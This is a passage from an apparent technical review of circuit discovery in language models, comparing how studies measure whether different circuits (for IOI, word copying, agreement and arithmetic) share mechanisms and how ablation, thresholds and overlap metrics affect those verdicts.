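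They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and an analyst who only wants to predict or control a model could also accept several explanations. This is reasonable for inputs on which the explanations make the same predictions. All 85 XOR circuits give the same outputs on all four possible inputs, but two circuits for a language task may give different outputs on an untested sentence.

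### Searching for circuits that differ

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method, DiscoGP, resembles Edge Pruning but sets the removed edges to zero. They call the result a "sheaf", meaning a circuit that can do the task with everything else switched off. After finding one circuit R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

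loss = L(fidelity) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λ꜀ L(completeness) + λₒ L(overlap)

L(overlap) = (1 ÷ |E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges and break the behaviour when removed. |E| is the number of edges in the model, and each λ weights one term. The search learns a score lₑ for each edge, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for edges the search is more likely to keep.

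For IOI, the penalised searches produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name on every prompt. The circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave an index of 0.185. The penalised searches also found pairs with little overlap on eight other test sets, with indices from 0.051 to 0.110.

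The two IOI circuits differ mostly in how they connect components, and less in which components they use. Each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, and their node index is 0.64, compared with about 0.54 for random sets of the same sizes.

Twenty penalised searches for IOI found circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Adding runs can shrink this shared set but never enlarge it, so its small size is less striking than it seems. A circuit of just those 11 edges still predicted the right name more than 90% of the time.

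Chen and colleagues then reduced these 11 edges to three, which scored 86.7% on their own. The three edges form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head suppresses copying, and in the intact model it pushes the output away from the correct name.

The wiring suggests that such a circuit could pick "Mary" by counting names. Nothing reaches the head's query or key, so it must give every token equal attention. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would then penalise "John" twice, because that name appears twice, and "Mary" once. If this is right, the circuit doesn't use the steps in the 2022 explanation, and it works only because the ablation has disabled the head's normal attention.

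Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which they take as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from choosing between the names at random. The chain alone can't explain this drop, because removing one edge disables it as completely as removing two. The extra damage must involve other paths that use the same edges.

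When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits when the IOI prompts were split into two groups by the order of the names. The paper concludes that the model can do without the three edges. However, the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. Each group may therefore be an easier task than IOI, because a circuit could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated.

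### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect such alternatives because a model has so many possible circuits. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five edges from ten. If each choice's total effect on the output rounds to one of 100 values, at least two choices must have the same rounded effect.

The general version assumes that the edges' effects on the logits roughly add up. Suppose a circuit keeps s of E edges, no edge changes any logit by more than B, and the analyst records D logits across all prompts. Rounding to the nearest multiple of δ leaves at most

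K = (⌈2sB ÷ δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

possible results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K ways to choose s edges from E, two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With enough additional circuits, two of them must also have little overlap. A difference in logits that is small compared with the model's lead for its top answer won't change that answer.

The argument shows that two circuits match each other, but the theorem separately assumes that they match the full model. The argument also applies only to small datasets. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If δ is as large as B, K exceeds the number of circuits once D passes about 20, which is ten prompts with two names each. Alternative circuits may well exist for larger datasets, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

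### Whether the intact model uses them all

Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms are active when the model runs normally, which is a stronger claim than that many circuits can do the task. They contrast their circuits with backups, which become active only after damage to the model.

The paper's own removal test counts against a simple version of this claim. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If that other circuit were an independent mechanism running alongside the first, the model should have kept much of its ability. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges interfere once the first circuit is gone. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, so the drop partly reflects how the circuit was selected.

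Scoring circuits only on the task's answer also makes it easier to find alternatives. A circuit gets a perfect score if it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks thousands of other words above both. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two objectives, one that rewarded only the right choice on the task and one that used KL divergence to match the model's full output. For IOI, the lowest index between any two circuits was 0.064 with the task objective and 0.340 with KL divergence. They think KL divergence makes circuits look alike by forcing them to keep edges unrelated to the task. Alternatively, it may rule out circuits that get the answer in ways the model doesn't.

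Setting the other edges to zero prevents them from carrying any information about the prompt, so the circuits are sufficient in that setting. But the intact model never runs in that setting, and the three-edge circuit appears to depend on it.

The overlap penalty doesn't cause all of the variation, since ACDC returns different circuits when the order of heads changes, and EAP does so when only the names in the prompts change. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-2 small contains many subgraphs that can choose between two names, but they don't show that it uses all of them.

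### The same task with common and rare words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, changed something that shouldn't matter to it, and tested whether the resulting differences between circuits affected what the circuits could do. In the task, the model had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with random ones.

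The words came from four bands, based on how often they appear in the models' training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words, matched across bands for length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands and sampled words in proportion to their frequency. ACDC ran on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. Each model had one pruning threshold, chosen on the control condition, so differences between bands couldn't come from tuning the threshold separately for each band.

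| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency | Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% | 13.7% |

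In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit for rare words and one for common words share only about a third of their combined edges, but two circuits for the same frequency band overlap almost as little. The low overlap alone therefore does not show that the model copies the two kinds of word differently. Word frequency does influence which edges ACDC selects, because the gap between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model, but the gap is only 0.013 to 0.032.

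### Running each circuit on the other's prompts

A transfer test runs a circuit found under one condition on another condition's prompts. In all five models, the circuits were only about 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on their own condition's prompts than on those of other conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% on their own and 86% on the others.

The scores behind that average differed by direction. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and tended to contain the edges that common words needed. Even so, someone who had found only a common-word circuit would predict the copying of rare words less well.

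Transfer efficiency is a narrower measure. It starts with the core, the edges selected in all five conditions, and adds edges specific to one band:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain in accuracy on the band's own prompts

For Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 elsewhere, 97% as much. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028 in any model. If the added edges performed a computation that only one band needed, they should have helped that band much more than the rest.

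It is not entirely clear which edges this test added. Makou and colleagues define them as edges selected in only one condition, but they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the gap between the core and full circuits to two decimal places. These findings would be consistent if the test had added all of a circuit's non-core edges, including those shared with other bands. High transfer would then be less surprising. The results for whole circuits don't depend on which edges the test added.

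Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits in every model above 70M. A majority can work where an intersection fails, as the example with interchangeable edges A and B shows. If each of five runs keeps exactly one of the two, neither may appear in all five, but one must appear in at least three. With three or more interchangeable edges, it could happen that none appears in a majority of runs. In the copying circuits, most induction heads in the larger models had edges in the core, as expected if all the bands use the usual copying mechanism.

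These results depend little on the threshold. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three but transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. EAP-IG selected substantially different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also showed no consistent advantage on their own band. The largest advantage at any circuit size was 4.6 points.

The choice of ablation is harder to dismiss. Under resampling, the added edges helped their own band by an extra 0.016 to 0.029, a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 0.012, but the three largest models were also close to failing the task, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation, no model's advantage was significant. Makou and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to resampling. Yet in the three largest models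 the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resampling, at 0.048 to 0.069, so the lack of significance may reflect noisier measurements, and a small real difference between the bands remains possible.

### Selected edges and selected components

The transfer results above come from edge-level scoring, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Source-level scoring is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if ACDC selected at least one of them. For example, if a head has 100 outgoing edges and only one is in the circuit, source-level scoring keeps all 100.

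The core, meaning the edges common to all conditions, had accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99 when scored at source level and 0.12 to 0.62 when scored at edge level. The difference ranged from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B. An analyst who used only source-level scores could have concluded that the core was a nearly complete explanation in the larger models, when most of the accuracy came from connections outside the circuit.

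Two edge sets that run through the same components can be almost the same circuit when tested at source level, because the test restores the connections that distinguish them. High transfer at source level is therefore weak evidence that the selected edges are interchangeable.

### Swapping internal states

Circuits can perform equally well on each other's prompts while representing information differently. To check for this, Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and counted how often the model produced the first prompt's target word. In the four larger models this happened at least 94% of the time, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

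This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks from the numbers. The reported results are from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late layer in the other two. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer. A successful swap shows that both bands represent the answer in a compatible form, but the model could have reached it differently in each band. Swaps at earlier layers or at single components would give more evidence about the steps leading to the answer.

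A swap is more informative if the analyst also tries a donor that should fail. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied questions about cycles, such as which day comes two days after Wednesday. They found a small set of MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B for each of seven cycles, including weekdays and months. The sets overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.122.

They then ran a prompt from one task, such as months, while zeroing the neurons from another task's circuit, such as weekdays. This reduced the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Next they filled those neurons with activations from a weekday prompt and measured

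restoration = (lead after filling − lead after zeroing) ÷ (original lead − lead after zeroing)

Restoration was 0.651 higher on average when the weekday prompt moved the same number of steps in the same direction as the month prompt than when it used a different shift. Some of the information in the neurons' activations must therefore be specific to the operation. The experiment doesn't show that whole mechanisms are interchangeable, because Desai and Pendharkar studied neurons in only one layer and left the rest of the model running, and only three of the seven circuits still met their standard on new prompts.

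### A case known to differ

High transfer between word bands would mean little if the same tests gave high transfer between circuits that do different things. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, a small transformer had either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

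They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they ablated whole groups of components in these seven. In six, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. They ran the full set of circuit tests on these six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
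|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy on its own rule | 99.9% | – |
| Circuit accuracy on the other rule | – | 57.7% |
| Transfer efficiency | – | −5.6% |

The negative transfer efficiency means that edges specific to one rule slightly harmed performance on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clean. The control doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, or that compete inside a model trained on ordinary text.

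### The agreement task and the remaining limits

Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with subject–verb agreement, where the model predicted "is" or "are" after a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. This gave another 75 circuits. The main analysis used three bands of nouns matched for length. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from the same band.

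Unlike in copying, circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common nouns to rare ones than the reverse. This supports the idea that the opposite pattern in copying came from circuit size. Only Pythia-410M's circuits did significantly better on their own band, and the advantage was just 0.019. The researchers didn't repeat the swaps or the source-level comparison for this task.

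Both tasks are simple, and all the pretrained models belong to one family. ACDC ignores token positions, so the test would miss a difference if two bands used the same edge at different positions. The study also can't detect different features passing through the same edge. The smallest advantage the copying tests could reliably detect was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

Decoding the residual stream layer by layer, separately from the circuit comparison, did reveal a real effect of word frequency: the prediction settled later for rare words (at 78–90% of the model's depth) than for common ones (61–72%). Circuits can therefore transfer well between two kinds of input that the model processes somewhat differently.

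### A procedure for comparing two circuits

These studies suggest an order of work for an analyst who has found different circuits under conditions X and Y:

1. Repeat each search on fresh prompts, with the settings unchanged. If two circuits for X differ as much as a circuit for X and one for Y, the difference in edges is no evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three repeats, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
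2. Run every circuit on held-out prompts from both conditions, keeping only the selected edges. Report both directions, and try more than one replacement value. Include random circuits of the same size, and check the full output as well as the choice between two answers.
3. Swap internal states between X and Y at several layers, including layers before the answer is available. Use some donors that carry the wrong information, to check that the swap doesn't succeed with any plausible activation.
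4. Put a pair of conditions with known, separate mechanisms through the same tests. If the tests find no difference there, they can't support the claim that X and Y share a mechanism.
5. To claim that the model has two independent mechanisms for one behaviour, remove each circuit from the full model separately and then remove both. The behaviour should survive either removal alone but not the two together.

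The transfer test works only with circuits that leave out most of the model. The full model is a perfectly faithful circuit for both X and Y, so it transfers perfectly between them whether or not they share a mechanism. A very large circuit has nearly the same problem. ACDC kept about 31% of Pythia-70M's edges but 2.8% of Pythia-1.4B's, so high transfer is more informative in the larger model.

Poor transfer from X to Y is also ambiguous. Y may use a different mechanism, or the search on X may have dropped an edge that X hardly needs and Y needs more. An analyst can test the second possibility by lowering the threshold for X. If a few more edges make the circuit work on Y and also help on X, the original threshold was probably too strict. If the circuit still fails on Y when it is several times larger, a different mechanism becomes more likely.

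Repeating searches uses the most compute. The extractions for the copying study took about 736 GPU-hours, although its largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

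## Judging a claim that a new input runs through the same circuit

A transfer test compares circuits over hundreds of prompts, but a safety argument may depend on a single prompt. An analyst has found a circuit on a set of tested prompts (the reference circuit), and someone claims that a new prompt runs through the same circuit. The claim has at least three readings:

- Overlap: a search on the new prompt finds mostly the same components or edges.
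- Sufficiency: the reference circuit reproduces the model's output on the new prompt when everything else is ablated.
- Same information: the circuit's components carry the same information on the new prompt as on the tested ones.

A prompt can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the analyst has to say which reading the argument needs.

### What each reading needs and leaves unproved

To test overlap, the analyst needs a circuit for the new prompt alone. Its edge scores are noisy because there are no other prompts to average over. The share of this new circuit that lies inside the reference circuit matches the claim better than the Jaccard index, which falls when the reference circuit contains parts that the new prompt doesn't need. But a high share is weak evidence if the reference circuit is very large, or if every task uses the same components.

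To test sufficiency, the analyst runs the reference circuit on the new prompt with everything else ablated and compares the result with the full model's output, even where the full model is wrong. Passing this test doesn't show that the intact model relies on the circuit. For example, suppose an IOI circuit contains the backup name mover heads but not the ordinary name movers. Ablating everything outside the circuit disables the name movers, which makes the backups start copying. The circuit might then give the right name, although the backups do little in the intact model.

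To test whether the components carry the same information, the analyst has to examine what they write, or swap their activations between prompts and see whether the answer changes as expected. Passing this test still doesn't show what the rest of the model is doing. In the earlier P + Q example, Q wrote +2 as usual on the new prompt, but P had dropped from 5 to 0, so the output was 2 instead of 7.

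The settings can change the verdict on one prompt. Suppose the logit difference on the new prompt is the sum of three components. A writes 1.0, B writes 0.3 and C writes 0.4, for a total of 1.7. The reference circuit is {A, B}. If the analyst measures each component's effect by setting it to zero, the overlap depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | New prompt's circuit | Share inside {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
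| 0.5 | {A} | 100% |
| 0.35 | {A, C} | 50% |
| 0.2 | {A, B, C} | 67% |

The sufficiency test keeps A and B and replaces C, so its result depends on the replacement:

| Replacement for C | Logit difference | Share of full model's | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tested prompts (0.4) | 1.7 | 100% | Right |
| Zero | 1.3 | 76% | Right |
| Value on a corrupted prompt (−1.4) | −0.1 | −6% | Wrong |

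If the circuit has to recover 80% of the logit difference, it passes only with mean ablation. If it only has to give the same answer as the model, it also passes with zero ablation.

The cut-off also affects overlap in real models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As the circuits grew, their overlap across the three formats rose to a peak and then fell. The paper interprets the peak as a compact shared core, with more format-specific neurons further down the ranking. An analyst who checked only one circuit size could report an overlap much lower than the peak.

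### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani's experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* show how far the verdict on overlap can move. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these prompt circuits. They then calculated

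reuse = average of (|S ∩ Cᵢ| ÷ |Cᵢ|) over all prompts i

where S is the task's circuit, Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, and the bars count components. This measures consistency, meaning how much of a typical prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG as the scoring method, the results across tasks and models were:

| Unit | Share of prompts in which it must recur | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
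| Heads and MLP blocks | 50% | 88.6% (median) |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 85% | 60.8% (mean) |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 100% | 38.5% (mean) |
| MLP neurons | 50% | 3.9% (median) |

The table mixes medians and means, so the exact differences between rows aren't meaningful. Still, depending on the rule and the unit, the task's circuit contains most of a prompt's circuit, less than half of it, or almost none of it.

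The high figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG task circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% has 23 components. Two circuits that each consist of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 20, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.77 whatever the prompts are about.

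This makes specificity as important as consistency. A circuit is specific if it matters more for its own task than for other tasks. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit with zeros and measured

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. Yet for every task except Boolean logic, ablating the task's own circuit clearly did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. An analyst who compared the circuit only with random components would conclude that it was specific to the task.

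Neuron circuits were specific, with specificity gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. IOI was an exception on specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged. Circuits made of learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits. None of these types of unit gave circuits that were both consistent and specific.

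The choice of replacement value doesn't seem to explain the lack of specificity. When Li and Subramani repeated the tests with the mean activation at each token position over the corrupted prompts, the gaps for heads and MLP blocks were still small, at 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. The accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for both scoring methods, though the correlations for neurons were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80. But they retested the same circuits, so the results don't show whether a search with another replacement value would have selected the same components.

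The study's overlap figures give an idea of what should count as high. Suppose a new prompt's circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.4 with the reference circuit. That is higher than the overlap between the circuits EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task (0.23), but lower than the overlap between the circuits EAP-IG finds for two different tasks (0.56).

Looking only at components that no other task uses worked for just one of the six tasks Li and Subramani studied. They split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts. For addition, ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged performance on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself.

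In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt. A new prompt that runs through these shared components may have very little in common with the tested prompts beyond being text.

Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as evidence that the tasks share computational steps. Li and Subramani object that heads needed for every task would produce the same overlap. However, Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the shared components, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out, which is better evidence than overlap alone. The 2026 paper also cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who found that the model reused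 the IOI circuit on altered prompts but with additional input edges. This counts as "the same circuit" only if the claim allows added edges. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* advises assuming neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

Similarly worded prompts could also produce overlapping circuits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) controls for this with a task whose prompts contain the same equations as the arithmetic task but require no calculation. If this task's circuit overlaps heavily with the arithmetic circuit, the shared components may be responding to the text of the equations.

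### The same heads with different signals

Two prompts can use the same head for different reasons. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace what makes a head attend where it does. Before normalisation, a head's attention from one token to another is

score = x₁ᵀ Ω x₂ = Σₖ (x₁ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x₂)

Here x₁ is the residual stream at the token the head attends from, x₂ is the residual stream at the token it attends to, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. Each pair acts like a separate channel through which earlier components can influence the head.

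The method, ACC++, ranks what every earlier component writes along every direction by its estimated effect on the head's attention, then removes these contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues call the removed contributions signals. They trace signals backwards from the components that directly affect the answer, so each edge of the finished circuit is a signal. This takes one run on one prompt and needs no corrupted prompt. It still involves a choice of replacement value, because subtracting a contribution amounts to setting it to zero along one direction.

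They traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and two orders of names. In one order, the right answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other, it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They clustered the circuits by the edges and directions they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording.

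The most interesting difference in GPT-2 small was at head 9 in layer 9, written (9,9), a name mover. Between representative circuits from each cluster, the signals reaching this head at the same token had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. When the answer is "Kelly", four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same mark at "to", and the match makes (9,9) attend to "Kelly". When the answer is "Justin", which comes first, that mark can't identify it. The signals instead have more general descriptions, such as tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier in a parallel structure.

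An analyst who records only which heads are used would assign both kinds of prompt to the same circuit. If the new prompt swaps the names, both prompts could use the same heads even though those heads carry different information.

Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals and another step of the same automated pipeline judged them. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, and its attention threshold is based on a rule of thumb.

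"The same information" is also ambiguous. Suppose a head reads a single variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Its input could point in opposite directions for the two orders even though the model performs the same computation on both. The descriptions suggest a larger difference than this, but the negative cosine similarity doesn't establish it. Analysts therefore have to say whether they are claiming that a component carries the same variable or the same value of that variable. For most purposes the claim should be about the variable, since the value of a name mover's output changes whenever the names do.

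A multilingual version of the experiment gave similar results. In the model mGPT, IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by name order and then by language. The languages shared components but used partly different signals. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance at 0.83, although this is based on only six language pairs.

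Different edges do not necessarily mean different processing. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare words can have different edges yet work almost equally well on each other's prompts. Of the edges found for only one kind of word, 87–93% appeared in just one of three repeat searches, so most were probably noise. But circuits that perform similarly on average can still differ on individual prompts. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78–93% of prompts. For the remaining prompts, the verdict on sufficiency depends on which of the two circuits the analyst published.

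These findings are compatible. Makou and colleagues changed the prompts' words but not their structure, and didn't examine features inside components. Franco and colleagues changed the structure and examined the signals, but didn't test whether a circuit found on one name order works on the other. The claim that a new input runs through the same circuit could therefore be true even if overlap is low, or false even if it is high.

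### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

A new prompt can pass the sufficiency test because the reference circuit contains more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, demonstrates this by mixing tasks deliberately. One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG and kept 5% of the edges. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything, faithfulness was:

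| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit, and 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Under the sufficiency reading, an addition prompt and an entity-binding prompt run through the same circuit. This is true of the mixed circuit, but it gives no reason to expect test results on addition to hold for entity binding.

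Nobody would mix these two tasks by accident, but prompts for one task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and ran it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure only if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the variation expected from sampling the test prompts. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants:

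| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit's faithfulness can drop sharply even when a person would see no change of task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

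The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Sequence completion transferred perfectly, so not every change in the prompt matters. The 86 one-way results could occur without separate mechanisms, because one variant may need only part of the circuit that the other needs. Some of these failures might also disappear at a looser cut-off. The allowance for noise came from resampling the test prompts without repeating the search, so it omits variation between searches. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

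Overlap was nearly useless for telling these cases apart. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. An overlap of 0.5 between a new prompt's circuit and the reference circuit would therefore be weak evidence about whether the reference circuit works on that prompt.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit. They score every edge on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores and then find one circuit per cluster. When they mixed IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, each of the seven clusters contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method put most prompts from the two variants in different clusters. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked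 on different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random groups of the same prompts produced this separation in two cases.

For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. In these single-task experiments, the researchers also gave the method the number of groups to find, which an analyst usually wouldn't know. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. Clustering can therefore help an analyst notice that a reference set mixes very different mechanisms, as it might with the sentence templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, but it can't yet establish whether a particular input runs through the same circuit.

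### Whether the same circuit predicts the right answer

People usually care about the circuit because they want to know how the model will behave on the new input. Three studies use different methods to test whether circuit similarity predicts that behavior.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, does without a pruning threshold. Sun's "soft circuit" gives every edge a number, which is the average change in the loss when that edge is ablated:

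c(e) = E[ L(model without e) − L(model) ]

To compare two kinds of problem, Sun ranks the edges by these numbers for each kind and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The two soft circuits count as equivalent if the correlation is at least α.

Sun divided addition into 64 kinds of problem by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, all 64 belonged to one family at α = 0.4. At α = 0.6 there were about five families, and as α approached 1 each kind of problem formed its own. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79. The method has no cut-off on edges, but the analyst still has to choose one for similarity.

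The word "equivalent" is also misleading here, because correlation isn't transitive. If X has a correlation of 0.6 with Y, and Y has a correlation of 0.6 with Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as 0.6² − 0.8² = −0.28. So a new prompt could be equivalent to one tested kind of problem, and that kind equivalent to a second, even if the prompt doesn't resemble the second. Spearman's correlation also gives every edge's rank the same weight, even though most edges hardly matter.

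Some of the differences matched differences in behaviour. At α = 0.6, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number were in separate families, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum. In some cases, the model's accuracy differed by more than 20% between the two orders. Sun also studied another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions made only of "not", "True" and "False". Adding brackets never changes the value of such an expression, but the model used significantly different soft circuits for expressions with brackets, and its accuracy was 40% lower on them.

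A different circuit isn't always a bad sign, though. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value, so the model should process it differently. The model did process it differently, and its accuracy was much more stable. Whether a new input should run through the same circuit depends on whether it calls for the same procedure.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, come closest to a test for single inputs. They gave 13 models 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model, the numeric circuit was the top 1% of MLP neurons on the problems in digits. They measured its overlap with the circuit for each language, and each problem's "loading" on it, which is the sum of the numeric circuit's attribution scores on that problem. The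 scores came from the model's own answers, so the method needs no answer key.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Median correlation between loading and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 is well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the neurons, though by most standards it would still mean a different circuit. Models with a higher overlap for English were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

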